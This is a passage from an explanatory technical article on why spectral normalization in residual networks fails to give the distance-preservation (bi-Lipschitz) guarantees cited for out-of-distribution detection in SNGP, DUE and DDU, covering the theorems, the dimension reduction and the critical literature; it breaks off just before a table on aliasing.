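# Why distance-preservation guarantees fail in spectrally normalized networks

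## What does spectral normalization promise, and on what conditions?

An image classifier returns an answer for every image, often with high confidence, even when the image resembles nothing in its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to catch such inputs. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, and when the score is high, the system withholds its prediction and refers the case to a person. Spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer of a network can stretch its input, is commonly used to make these scores reliable. The usual justification is a theorem about distances. The theorem is true, but the networks people train in practice violate most of its conditions.

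In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) predicted how individuals would respond to a medical treatment, using about 750 records derived from the Infant Health and Development Program, and passed 10% of the cases to an expert. The root-mean-square error was 0.91 when they picked those cases at random and 0.48 when they picked the cases with the highest uncertainty. This improvement depends entirely on the uncertainty score identifying the right patients to pass on.

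A classifier's ordinary confidence is a poor score for detecting inputs unlike the training data. It grows with the distance between an input and the boundary that separates the classes, so an input far from all the training data, but well to one side of the boundary, gets high confidence. A detector needs the distance from the training data instead. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin et al., 2020) derives this need from a worst-case argument, in which inputs outside the domain of the training data may have any label. The strategy with the smallest worst-case loss keeps the model's prediction inside the domain, gives every class the same probability outside it, and mixes the two according to the probability that the input lies inside. Setting that mixture requires some measure of how far the input is from the training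 data.

Distance between raw images is a poor measure of their similarity, since shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change almost every value in it. Methods of this kind therefore measure distance between features, the vector of numbers that the network's feature extractor computes from an input and passes to the output layer. Ordinary training does not prevent the feature extractor from mapping clearly different inputs to nearly the same features, a problem called feature collapse. If an unfamiliar input has the same features as a training image, the output layer cannot tell them apart, and the detector fails.

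van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrate the effect in two dimensions. They train a network to separate two round clusters of points, then pass through it a grid of points that belong to neither. The unconstrained network squeezes the whole plane onto a line, and a marked point that began well away from both clusters lands on top of one of them. Under spectral normalization, in a network with residual connections (explained below), the plane bends but the marked point keeps its relative position.

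Training can push a network toward collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues prove that when the output layer is a Gaussian process (a statistical model described in the next paragraphs), the training objective contains a penalty that falls as the features of the training points line up. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) describes a related effect in ordinary classifiers. Driving the training loss toward zero stretches the few directions that separate the classes and leaves the network insensitive to the others. An unfamiliar input may differ from the training data in those other directions.

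### SNGP, DUE and DDU

Much of the debate over spectral normalization concerns SNGP, DUE and DDU, which estimate uncertainty with one pass through one network, whereas older approaches average over several networks or several passes. All three methods apply spectral normalization to a network with residual connections, but they differ in what they put on top of the network's features.

Liu and colleagues introduced SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, in 2020. It replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity between an input and the training points. In the basic form, two feature vectors at distance d have similarity exp(−d²/2), which is 1 when they coincide, about 0.61 at distance 1 and about 0.01 at distance 3. When an input has almost no similarity to any training point, the variance of the prediction rises to its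 maximum, so the variance can serve as the warning. An exact Gaussian process requires too much computation for large datasets, so SNGP approximates it with a fixed set of random cosine functions, 1,024 in the image experiments.

DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, also ends in a Gaussian process but approximates it with a small set of learned reference points in feature space. Ten points are enough for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), by Mukhoti and colleagues, fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features and treats inputs with low density as unfamiliar. Each of these output methods uses only the features, so none can undo a collapse in earlier layers.

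### Distances and the bounds on them

The Euclidean distance between two inputs, written ‖x − y‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch such a distance. A function with Lipschitz constant 3 never puts two outputs more than three times as far apart as their inputs. A function with a constant below 1 is called a contraction and brings every pair of points closer together.

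A small Lipschitz constant is no protection against collapse. The function that sends every input to zero has the smallest constant possible and destroys everything. Protection requires a bound from the other side as well. A feature extractor h is bi-Lipschitz if there are two constants L1 and L2, both finite and both above zero, such that for every pair of inputs

L1 · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L2 · ‖x − y‖

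The upper bound, L2, keeps the features from changing sharply when the input changes in a meaningless way, such as through pixel noise. The lower bound, L1, rules out feature collapse because the features of any two inputs must be at least L1 times as far apart as the inputs themselves. It also makes h injective, meaning that two different inputs never share an output.

Spectral normalization controls only the Euclidean distance between the network's inputs, whereas Liu and colleagues state their condition for a distance that is meaningful for the data, such as the difference in meaning between two sentences. In their 2022 paper, they argue that a bound on Euclidean distance still gives a bound on the meaningful distance, but a looser one, depending on how much the two distances differ locally. Their example is the word "not", which barely changes the input but reverses the sentence's meaning.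 If the change in meaning is, say, a hundred times the Euclidean change, the lower constant for meaning is a hundred times smaller, so even a perfect guarantee about Euclidean distance gives a much weaker one about meaning.

For a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the Lipschitz constant is easy to characterize. It is the spectral norm of W (also called the operator norm), the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, and it equals the largest singular value of the matrix. Spectral normalization estimates this number at every training step by power iteration, a procedure that multiplies a trial vector by the matrix again and again and approaches the largest singular value from below. It then compares the estimate, λ, with a chosen ceiling, the coefficient c:

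W becomes c · W / λ if λ is greater than c; otherwise W stays as it is.

With c = 3, a layer with an estimated norm of 4.5 has its weights multiplied by two thirds, while a layer with an estimated norm of 2 keeps its weights. When one function follows another, their joint Lipschitz constant is at most the product of their individual constants. ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative values with zero and has constant 1. Two normalized layers with a ReLU between them therefore have a joint constant of at most c², if the norm estimates are right.

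Spectral normalization by itself only limits how much a network can stretch distances. The lower bound, L1, comes from the architecture, so a plain network can collapse its inputs as thoroughly as any other even when it is heavily normalized.

### The residual-block theorem

A residual block computes f(x) = x + g(x). The function g is the branch, typically two convolutions with activations, and x itself passes along the skip connection and joins the branch's output at the end. Suppose that the branch has Lipschitz constant a, with a below 1. Then for any two inputs x and y:

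f(x) − f(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y))

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ ‖x − y‖ − ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≥ (1 − a) · ‖x − y‖

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ (1 + a) · ‖x − y‖

The lower bound uses the reverse triangle inequality (the length of a sum is at least the difference of the lengths), and the upper bound uses the ordinary triangle inequality. The skip connection passes on the whole difference between the two inputs, and the branch can cancel at most a fraction a of it, so at least a fraction 1 − a remains.

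The factors multiply across a stack of n such blocks, so the stack is bi-Lipschitz with L1 = (1 − a)^n and L2 = (1 + a)^n. Liu and colleagues credit the result to theoretical work by Bartlett, Evans and Long. Its use for uncertainty estimation appears to have been new in 2020.

The standard image network in these experiments, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers, has 12 residual blocks, so the exponent in the bounds is 12. The table gives both bounds at several values of a, with the ratio between them.

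| Branch constant a | Lower bound L1 | Upper bound L2 | L2 / L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 | 530,000 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,200 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 | 0 | 4,096 | no limit |

At a = 0.9, every condition of the theorem holds, but the guarantee is almost useless because it only requires two images at distance 10 to have features at least 10⁻¹¹ apart. Most networks run in single-precision arithmetic, which cannot resolve a difference that small between numbers near 1, so the computed features could be identical even when the theorem holds.

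The ratio in the last column matters even more for detection, because a detector compares distances. If a familiar input is at distance 1 from some training image and an unfamiliar input is at distance d, the familiar input's features may be as far as L2 from the training image's features, and the unfamiliar input's features may be as near as L1 · d. The theorem guarantees that the unfamiliar input's features are farther away only if L1 · d exceeds L2, which at a = 0.9 requires d to be above 2 × 10¹⁵. Distances between images don't differ by that factor in any dataset that anyone would use.

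These are worst cases, and a real network may behave far better. To reach the lower bound, each of the 12 branches has to cancel nine tenths of the same difference. The theorem doesn't show that such cases are rare, so evidence for that has to come from measurement. A much smaller value of a would make the theorem strong, but it would also leave the branches with little influence on the output. Liu and colleagues warn that an overly strict bound pushes the network toward the identity mapping and harms its ability to generalize.

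At a = 1 the lower bound is zero. In both the 2020 and the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues state their proposition for constants up to and including 1, although their definition of bi-Lipschitz requires a positive lower constant and the 2020 proof assumes a constant strictly below 1. Including 1 allows a block to map every input to the same output. For example, suppose a branch consists of a convolution, a ReLU and another convolution. The first convolution copies its input and adds a constant large enough to make every value positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. The second copies the result with the sign reversed and adds the constant back. The branch then outputs −x, and the block outputs x − x = 0 for every image in the dataset. Both convolutions have spectral norm 1, so normalization with c = 1 would not change them.

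The critical literature contains a different error. In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) give a lower constant of 1/(1 + L) for a residual block whose branch has Lipschitz constant L, and credit it to the 2019 work of Behrmann and colleagues on invertible residual networks. This constant is too large. If the branch is g(x) = −Lx, the block computes (1 − L)x and multiplies every distance by 1 − L, which is smaller than 1/(1 + L) for any L between 0 and 1. With L = 0.9, the true factor is 0.1 and the printed one is about 0.53. Over 12 blocks, the mistaken constant gives a lower bound of about 0.00045, which is more than 400 million times too large. The constant 1/(1 + L) is correct for the inverse of the block, where it is the smallest factor by which distances can change from output to input. The error does not affect the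 main argument of Smith and colleagues, whose own proof for residual blocks gives 1 − L.

### The conditions

The proof that a stack of residual blocks preserves distances with the constants above requires all of the following conditions to hold.

1. The features have as many dimensions as the input. Smith and colleagues prove that no function into a space of fewer dimensions is bi-Lipschitz.
2. The skip connection carries x unchanged. If a block puts a convolution or a pooling operation on the skip, the term ‖x − y‖ in the proof gives way to something that may be much smaller, or zero.
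3. The constant a accounts for every operation in the branch, including any batch normalization (a layer that rescales each channel of the features), and not just for the convolutions.
4. The spectral norms are the true ones. An estimate that comes out too low lets the real norm exceed the ceiling.
5. The branch constant a is below 1.

Liu and colleagues stated the proposition in 2020 without requiring equal dimension, and added that requirement in 2022. Smith and colleagues write that the link between spectral normalization and the bi-Lipschitz property is valid only under conditions that "do not hold in practice". They name two departures in particular, reducing the dimension and using coefficients above 1. The second is simpler to avoid because the coefficient is independent of the architecture, so anyone training a network could meet that condition by changing one number.

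### Coefficients above 1

Work in this line mostly sets the spectral normalization coefficient c above 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use c = 3 for DUE, and Liu and colleagues use c = 6 for the Wide ResNet in SNGP. According to Smith and colleagues, coefficients between 3 and 6 are typical of earlier work.

The coefficient c limits each layer, but the theorem depends on the constant of the whole branch. If a branch contains two convolutions, each normalized to exactly c, its constant can be as large as c², which is 9 for c = 3 and 36 for c = 6. Putting a = 9 into the lower bound gives 1 − 9 = −8. Every function satisfies a negative lower bound on distance, including one that maps all images to a single point. The branch that outputs −x needs norms of only 1, so a limit of 3 allows it. The upper bound at c = 3 is 10 per block, or 10¹² over 12 blocks, which is also too loose to be of much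 use.

Normalization alone ensures that a two-layer branch satisfies the condition only if c is below 1. A coefficient of 0.95 gives a branch constant of about 0.9 (the third row of the table), for which the guarantee is 10⁻¹². The realistic alternative is a c of 1 or more, for which normalization alone gives no guarantee.

Developers set the coefficient c above 1 to improve accuracy. When Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 94.5% at c = 0.9, 95.8% at c = 3, and 95.5% with no normalization. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, accuracy was 90.6% at c = 0.9 and 92.5% at c = 3. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the lowest coefficient that did not significantly affect accuracy, and Liu and colleagues recommend the same kind of search, over values such as 0.9, 1, 2 and upward. This is a sensible way to tune a regularizer, but it doesn't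 ensure that the network satisfies a theorem that requires c < 1, because the search stops where accuracy recovers, which may be at 1 or above.

One serious defence of large coefficients is that c is only an upper bound, so the trained weights may meet the contraction condition even when the normalization does not enforce it. Smith and colleagues make this point about their own theorem, which also assumes a contraction. But the protection then depends on the particular trained network, and someone has to measure whether that network meets the condition.

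The other defence is that the nominal coefficient does not reflect a layer's true spectral norm. Liu and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers need a larger c because the procedure cannot precisely control the true spectral norm of a convolution, and because batch normalization and dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) rescale the layer in unexpected ways. However, van Amersfoort and colleagues report that for convolutions larger than 1×1 their approximation gives a lower bound on the exact value. This makes the problem worse, because a layer with a nominal norm of 3 may really have a norm above 3. An overestimate would have supported the defence, since a nominal 6 might then correspond to a harmless true norm.

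In an appendix on hyperparameters of the original SNGP paper, Liu and colleagues warn that a large c "may lead to the loss of bi-Lipschitz property", and they report setting c to 6.

### The concession, and the guarantee that outlived it

By 2022 the position had shifted. Directly after restating the proposition, Liu and colleagues write that strictly preserving distance is in practice "both impossible and likely undesirable". It is impossible because networks commonly project high-dimensional inputs into lower-dimensional representations, and undesirable because tight bounds on the branches restrict what the network can learn. They instead recommend "approximate" distance preservation, by relaxing the constant until the network is expressive enough.

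This is a fair account of practice, but the word "approximate" is misleading. An approximate version of a theorem would normally come with a weaker constant, but this proof gives no positive lower bound once the branch constant reaches 1. The recommended method is therefore a heuristic inspired by the theorem, and it has to be justified by experiments.

Liu and colleagues still make the stronger claim later in the same paper. They say that data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data) gives only a local guarantee near the training data, whereas spectral normalization gives a "global" guarantee over the entire input space, and they cite the proposition in support. They repeat the claim in the closing discussion. Neither passage mentions equal dimension or a branch constant below 1, and the paper's image experiments use a Wide ResNet that meets neither requirement by design.

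In the DUE paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues likewise call the Wide ResNet with spectral normalization "bi-Lipschitz" in their results, at a coefficient of 3, and present the property as the constraint that prevents feature collapse. But their conclusion acknowledges that the downsampling operations are not bi-Lipschitz and that nothing guarantees correct uncertainty estimates. The network maps the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to a feature vector of 640, so it could not be bi-Lipschitz at any coefficient.

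## Why can a network with fewer outputs than inputs not preserve every distance?

A position on a map takes two numbers, and the height of the ground there is one number. Any patch of unbroken ground, however small, has two places at the same height. Likewise, every continuous function that turns a longer list of numbers into a shorter one gives some different inputs the same output. A network that turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features is a function of this kind.

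Theorem 1 of Smith and colleagues gives the consequence for distances, which is that no function from Rⁿ (the set of all lists of n real numbers) to Rᵐ is bi-Lipschitz when m is smaller than n. This follows from a theorem that the topologist L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1911, so Smith and colleagues don't present it as new mathematics. But they observe that the literature on single-network uncertainty appeared to have overlooked it.

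### The proof

Suppose that h maps Rⁿ to Rᵐ, with m below n, and satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition with constants L1 and L2.

1. Because L1 is above zero, h is injective.
2. Moving an input by less than δ / L2 moves its output by less than δ, however small δ is. Therefore h is continuous.
3. Append n − m zeros to every output. The padded function H(x) = (h(x), 0, …, 0) maps Rⁿ to Rⁿ and is still injective and continuous.
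4. Call a set open if every point in it can move a little in any direction without leaving the set. By Brouwer's theorem, known as the invariance of domain, an injective and continuous function from an open subset of Rⁿ into Rⁿ has outputs that again form an open set.
5. Every output of H has a zero in its last place. Changing that zero slightly gives a point that is not an output of H, so the outputs do not form an open set. This contradicts step 4, and no such h can exist.

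Smith and colleagues give a slightly longer proof, but one of their supporting lemmas contains the last three steps and is enough by itself. The lemma is also stronger than the theorem, because it holds on every open subset of the input space. Any ball around a training image, however small, contains two different inputs with exactly the same features, so requiring the lower bound only near the training data doesn't help. The lemma assumes only continuity, so neither a smaller coefficient c nor a better skip connection changes the result.

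The Borsuk–Ulam theorem, unlike Brouwer's, shows how far apart the colliding inputs can be. It states that a continuous function from the surface of an n-dimensional ball to fewer than n numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. (At any moment, for example, two opposite points on the Earth have the same temperature and air pressure.) If a network has fewer features than inputs, the sphere of any radius r around any image therefore contains two inputs at distance 2r with identical features. The theorem also holds for the surface of a cube. If each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, the valid images form a cube, and opposite points on its surface are an image and its photographic negative. Every such network therefore gives some image the same features as its negative, although the theorem does not identify the image.

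Counting shows that many digital images must share a feature vector, even though the set of possible images is finite and topological arguments therefore don't apply. Each value in a CIFAR-10 image has 256 levels and takes one byte, so an image of 3,072 values takes 24,576 bits, while 640 single-precision features take 20,480 bits. There are therefore at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ times as many possible images as feature vectors.

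More precise arithmetic would not make the guarantee useful either. Two different images are at least 1/255 apart, so their features would have to be at least L1/255 apart. All the features would also have to fit into a ball with a radius of about 28 · L2, because no image is farther than about 28 from a mid-grey one. A 640-dimensional ball can hold one point for every possible image at that spacing only if L2/L1 is above roughly 25 million. With such constants, the theorem could guarantee a higher ranking for an unfamiliar input than for a familiar one only if the unfamiliar input were at least 25 million times as far away.

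### Walking without changing the features

Smith and colleagues also describe how to construct a collision. Near an input x, a differentiable network behaves almost like a linear map. The matrix of that map is the Jacobian J, which has one row per feature and one column per input value. For a small step t,

h(x + t) = h(x) + J·t + an error of the order of ‖t‖²

The Jacobian J has m rows and n columns, so its null space, the set of directions t where J·t = 0, has at least n − m dimensions. A step of length ε in the null space changes the features only by the error term, which is at most K·ε² for some constant K. We can then recompute the Jacobian and take another step in the new null space.

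Suppose the walk covers a distance of 10. With steps of 0.1, it takes 100 steps, and the features change by at most 100 · K · 0.01 = K. With steps of 0.01, it takes 1,000 steps, and the features change by at most 1,000 · K · 0.0001 = 0.1 · K. Shortening the steps further can make this change arbitrarily small, while the distance between the start and end stays the same.

The walk must be fairly straight to end far from its start. Smith and colleagues require only that no two steps point against each other, which is too weak. For example, 100 steps of length 0.1, all at right angles to one another, meet this requirement but end at a distance of 1 from the start, not 10. The argument works if each step stays close to the direction of the previous one, which is usually possible when the null space has thousands of dimensions. They acknowledge that this construction is less precise than their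 proof, and it served mainly as the basis for a practical search for colliding images.

After training, a network built from convolutions, ReLUs and averages is exactly linear within small regions of the input space, so the error term in the general formula is zero there. Almost every image therefore lies in a flat patch with at least n − m dimensions on which the features do not change at all. The patch may be tiny, since the network is linear only until some ReLU switches on or off.

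### Where the dimensions go

The theorem compares only a network's input and output, so it does not show where in between the loss occurs. Locating the loss requires counting the values at each stage. WRN-28-10, the Wide ResNet in the CIFAR-10 experiments, has three groups of residual blocks, which produce 160, 320 and 640 channels on grids of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 positions. ResNet-50, a common residual network for larger photographs, has four such groups.

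| Point in the network | WRN-28-10, 32×32 images | ResNet-50, 224×224 images |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| After the first group of blocks | 163,840 | 802,816 |
| After the second group | 81,920 | 401,408 |
| After the third group | 40,960 | 200,704 |
| After the fourth group | – | 100,352 |
| After global average pooling | 640 | 2,048 |
| Directions lost at each image, at least | 2,432 | 148,480 |

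The Wide ResNet first expands the image's 3,072 numbers to more than 50 times as many. Its last feature map still has 13 times as many numbers as the image. The count falls below 3,072 only at the end, when global average pooling replaces the 64 values of each channel with their mean.

Smith and colleagues conclude more broadly that models with downsampling layers cannot be bi-Lipschitz, but their theorem does not establish this when extra channels make up for the smaller grid. For example, a layer can cut an image into blocks of 2×2 pixels and stack the four pixels of each block as separate channels. This turns 32×32×3 numbers into 16×16×12, so the total stays at 3,072. The layer is equivalent to a convolution with stride 2, and it preserves every distance exactly.

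The strided layers of the Wide ResNet double the channels and quarter the positions, so they output half as many numbers as they receive. A layer that maps 163,840 numbers to 81,920 cannot be injective on its whole domain. If it is linear, the inputs that give any one output form a space of at least 81,920 dimensions. But the feature maps of all possible images occupy only a small part of the layer's domain, a set of at most 3,072 dimensions, so the layer may still map them all to different outputs.

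A layer with fewer outputs than inputs may or may not merge the points that earlier layers actually produce. Suppose one layer turns a number x into the pair (x, x), and the next layer keeps only the first number. The second layer would merge (1, 1) with (1, 5), but the pair (1, 5) never occurs, so the two layers together keep every x distinct. If the first layer produced (x², x) instead, the same second layer would merge x = 1 with x = −1. Whether the strided layers of the Wide ResNet merge any images therefore depends on the weights and on how fine detail passes through decimation (aliasing), not just on the number of inputs and outputs.

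Global average pooling leaves only 640 numbers to represent a 3,072-dimensional input, so no choice of weights can preserve every distance. Pooling removes any difference between two feature maps that averages to zero within each channel. For example, moving an activation from one corner of a feature map to another leaves the mean unchanged. Pooling also shrinks the remaining differences by at least a factor of 8. If all 64 values in a channel rise by 1, the distance is 8 before pooling and 1 afterwards.

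Designers use pooling because of this loss. In an idealized network with stride 1 and wrap-around borders, shifting the input image sideways shifts every feature map with it but leaves the means unchanged. A photograph and a shifted copy then have identical pooled features, although nearly every pixel differs. Real networks have strides and ordinary borders, so the equality is only approximate. This helps classification because the label "dog" doesn't depend on where the dog is in the picture.

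After pooling, the Jacobian has 640 rows and 3,072 columns, so at each image there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a small change does not affect the features to first order. On average, a small change in a random direction has at least 79% of its squared length in those directions.

Leaving out the Wide ResNet's pooling and passing all 40,960 numbers to the output layer would remove the obstacle, because Theorem 1 would no longer apply. But the output layer works best with a short feature vector. Liu and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper that Gaussian processes with the usual similarity functions tend to generalize poorly in high dimensions, which is why earlier work put a dimension-reducing network in front of them.

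ResNet-50 could not preserve every distance even without its final pooling. The image has 150,528 numbers and the last group of blocks outputs 100,352, so the network loses at least 50,176 directions before that pooling. Pooling raises the loss to almost 99% of all directions.

The two-dimensional demonstrations of spectral normalization avoid this problem. For the plots in which SNGP closely resembles an exact Gaussian process, Liu and colleagues used a network with a dense layer that expands 2 inputs to 128 features, followed by 12 residual layers of the same width. This network has 64 times as many features as inputs, while the Wide ResNet ends with about a fifth as many features as inputs. The plots are weak evidence about image classifiers because they only show what normalization can do when the network has enough dimensions.

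### Reductions in front of the output layer

Some methods shorten the feature vector again before the output layer. GPDNN, which Bradshaw and colleagues introduced in 2017, puts a Gaussian process on top of a neural network and adds a layer between them that cuts the features to 25 dimensions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues built DUE on GPDNN but removed this layer, saying that it increases the risk of feature collapse. They describe DUE's Gaussian process as sitting directly on the last convolutional layer, with 640 dimensions, but that layer outputs 40,960 numbers, which pooling reduces to 640.

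Removing the 25-dimensional layer reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Theorem 1 still applies to the 640 features, which must be insensitive to at least 2,432 directions, compared with at least 3,047 for the 25 features.

SNGP reduces the dimension further. According to the appendix of their 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues used a random Gaussian matrix to project the Wide ResNet's features to 128 dimensions before the Gaussian process. (The appendix's list of hyperparameters gives 128 as the projected dimension, but its prose attaches the number to layer normalization, apparently by mistake.) They used no projection for BERT, a language model. The formulas in the main text omit the projection and apply the Gaussian process directly to the network's features. In a third-party implementation, the Lightning UQ Box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.sngp*, the Gaussian process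 also takes 128 features by default and computes 1,024 random features from them.

Those 1,024 random features are all functions of the same 128 numbers, so they cannot distinguish two inputs that agree on those numbers. SNGP also applies layer normalization to the features, which subtracts their mean and divides by their spread. This makes feature vectors that differ only in overall level or scale almost the same, removing up to two more dimensions. With the projection, a CIFAR-10 image has at least 2,944 directions in which a change does not affect the uncertainty score to first order.

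Liu and colleagues report that later ablation studies found the model's performance "not sensitive to these values". The random projection to 128 dimensions may be harmless because it keeps nearly all the distances between the features. Alternatively, the features may already vary in only a few directions after training, so there is little left for the projection to lose. The first explanation has some mathematical support, which is part of a broader defence of dimension reduction.

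### Is it enough to preserve distances on the data manifold?

Theorem 1 covers all of Rⁿ, but almost all of Rⁿ consists of images that look like static, and a defender of spectral normalization can reply that those inputs don't matter. Natural images may lie on or near a manifold, a curved set that looks like ordinary k-dimensional space close up, with k far below 3,072. For example, photographs of a single object on a turntable lie on a curve, where k = 1, because the angle alone determines the picture. If k is small enough, the theorem doesn't rule out preserving distances on the manifold with 640 features.

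Liu and colleagues set up their theory this way, with inputs on a data manifold. In their 2020 and 2022 papers, they add that a network can approximately preserve distances even after a large reduction in dimension, citing Blum's 2006 work on random projection. This claim can be true only for a restricted set of inputs, because Theorem 1 rules out every positive lower constant on the full input space.

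Two bodies of mathematics support the reply. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma deals with a fixed, finite set of N points. Choose a tolerance ε between 0 and 1 and a number of dimensions k with

k ≥ 4 · ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For any set of N points, if k is large enough, some linear map to k dimensions keeps every squared distance between the points within a factor of 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and one can find it by drawing matrices at random. For one pair of points, the squared distance after a random projection is an average of k independent terms, so the probability of a large error falls exponentially as k grows. The number of pairs grows only with the square of N, so k needs to grow only with the logarithm of N and does not depend on the original dimension.

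CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images across its training and test sets. At a tolerance of 50% on squared distances, the lemma requires about 530 dimensions, and the distances themselves change by a factor between 0.71 and 1.22. A tolerance of 10% requires about 9,400 dimensions, three times as many as the images have, so the lemma offers no reduction at this precision.

Embedding theorems provide the other support. Whitney proved that almost every linear projection of a smooth k-dimensional manifold to 2k + 1 dimensions is injective. A projection merges two points only if it removes the direction of the line between them. It takes 2k numbers to specify a pair of points on the manifold, so the directions that join two of its points form a set of at most 2k dimensions. In a space of n > 2k + 1 dimensions, the set of all directions has n − 1 dimensions, which is more than 2k, so a randomly chosen direction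 almost certainly joins no two points of the manifold. Projecting along that direction merges no points, and repeating the step reduces the space to 2k + 1 dimensions. If the manifold is also closed and bounded, the projection can be chosen to be bi-Lipschitz on it, although the lower constant may be very small.

The table applies both results to the three sizes of feature vector. The distance factors come from the exact distribution of a random Gaussian projection and hold for all pairs among 60,000 fixed points with 99% probability.

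| Features | Method | Directions lost at each CIFAR-10 image, at least | Distance factors under a random projection | Largest manifold dimension that Whitney's result covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | DUE | 2,432 | 0.80 to 1.21 | 319 |
| 128 | SNGP | 2,944 | 0.58 to 1.49 | 63 |
| 25 | GPDNN | 3,047 | 0.21 to 2.2 | 12 |

These numbers seem to support the reply. A random projection to 640 dimensions would preserve the distances within CIFAR-10 with a ratio of about 1.5 between the two constants. The residual-block theorem gives a ratio of 11, even assuming a very strict branch constant of 0.1. A map can evidently lose thousands of directions and still keep these 60,000 images apart.

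But these results are about random linear maps, and a trained network isn't one. The lemma requires the points to be fixed before the matrix is drawn, whereas training chooses the network's weights after looking at the data. It chooses them to reduce a classification loss, and merging images of the same class can lower that loss. Training also makes the network much more sensitive to some directions than others, whereas a random projection is equally likely to shrink any direction. The lemma therefore doesn't cover GPDNN's 25-dimensional layer or the feature extractors of any of the three methods.

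Even SNGP's random projection does not quite meet the assumptions of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which requires that the points not depend on the random matrix. The matrix sits between the feature extractor and the output layer during training, so the extractor can adapt to it. The loss depends only on the 128 projected numbers, so it does not penalize the extractor for losing differences in the 512 directions that the projection removes. The distance factor of 0.58 holds for features fixed in advance, but for features trained this way it is at best a plausible estimate.

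A random projection of the raw pixels would satisfy all the assumptions but would be of little use, because its 640 features would faithfully reproduce the pixel distances that the methods use a trained network to avoid.

The manifold reply also does not cover inputs unlike the training data, which are the ones a detector exists to deal with. Liu and colleagues themselves write that the data a deployed model receives "can come from anywhere". Their examples of out-of-domain inputs for a handwritten-digit classifier are photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A guarantee that holds on the manifold of digits keeps different digits apart, but the network could still map a photograph of a truck to the same features as a seven.

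An embedding theorem for the manifold of familiar images does not cover points off the manifold. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma can cover an unfamiliar image, because it applies to any finite set of points, as long as nobody chose the image with knowledge of the projection. Including one more image adds only 60,000 pairs to the 1.8 billion already in the set. The lemma stops being useful when the set has to include every possible input. For all possible 8-bit images of CIFAR-10's size, the formula requires about 820,000 dimensions at a tolerance of 50%.

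The features must also collapse if the manifold is enlarged to include all natural images, or everything that a camera could record. Cameras add noise, and noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel moves an image in all 3,072 directions, so a set of noisy photographs has the full dimension of the input space. This case is realistic, since the corrupted CIFAR images on which Liu and colleagues tested SNGP include images with added noise.

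The lower bound applies to all directions equally, so losing 2,432 directions at each image violates it even if they contain only pixel noise and small shifts. Losing only noise and small shifts would do no harm and would probably help, because a feature extractor should ignore them, and some trained networks may work this way. But spectral normalization does not distinguish directions that carry noise from those that separate a truck from the digit seven. The training loss determines which directions are lost, and it is computed without examples of the unfamiliar inputs that the detector will have to recognize.

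## What do strided convolutions and pooling discard, and what gets through?

The strided layers of the Wide ResNet mostly discard fine detail, but they can also turn it into false coarse detail. Smith and colleagues argue that spectral normalization might work even though the original theorem doesn't apply, because coarse differences between images survive the network even when fine ones do not. The idea is plausible, but their proof contains an error, and their experiments only partly make up for it.

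### Strided layers and decimation

A convolution slides a small set of weights, the kernel, along a signal and computes a weighted sum at each position. With a stride of 2, the kernel moves two positions at a time. For example, a kernel that adds two neighbours turns the signal 4, 1, 3, 3, 0, 2 into 5, 4, 6, 3, 2 at stride 1 and into 5, 6, 2 at stride 2, which is every other value of the stride-1 result. A convolution with stride s equals an ordinary convolution followed by decimation, which keeps only every s-th sample. In a two-dimensional feature map, a stride of 2 in both directions keeps one position in four.

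*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) splits pooling in the same way. Average pooling is a convolution with equal weights followed by decimation. Max pooling takes the largest value in a window around every position and then decimates. The first step of max pooling already loses information because it keeps only the largest value in each window, so the windows (3, 1) and (3, 2) both give 3. ResNet-50 has one max-pooling layer near its input, and the Wide ResNet has none.

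The split also works for a whole residual block. *Structure and Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Smith, 2022), the doctoral thesis of the 2021 paper's first author, shows how to move every decimation in a block to its end. Activations act on each position separately, so applying them before or after decimation gives the same result. A convolution after decimation reads every second position of the original grid, so it equals a convolution with zeros inserted between its kernel weights, followed by decimation. The block then consists of a part without strides, followed by a single decimation with no learned parameters.

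### Aliasing

Any signal of evenly spaced samples is a sum of waves, and the discrete Fourier transform computes the size and phase of each one. In an image, slow waves carry broad areas of light and dark, while fast waves carry edges, texture and noise. The fastest wave on a grid alternates between high and low at every sample, completing half a cycle per sample. After decimation by 2, neighbouring samples are two original positions apart, so the fastest wave on the new grid completes a quarter of a cycle per original sample, which is the new grid's Nyquist limit. Waves above this limit still appear in the decimated signal, but as slower waves called aliases.

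The table shows a slow wave, with one cycle in eight samples, and a fast wave, with three.

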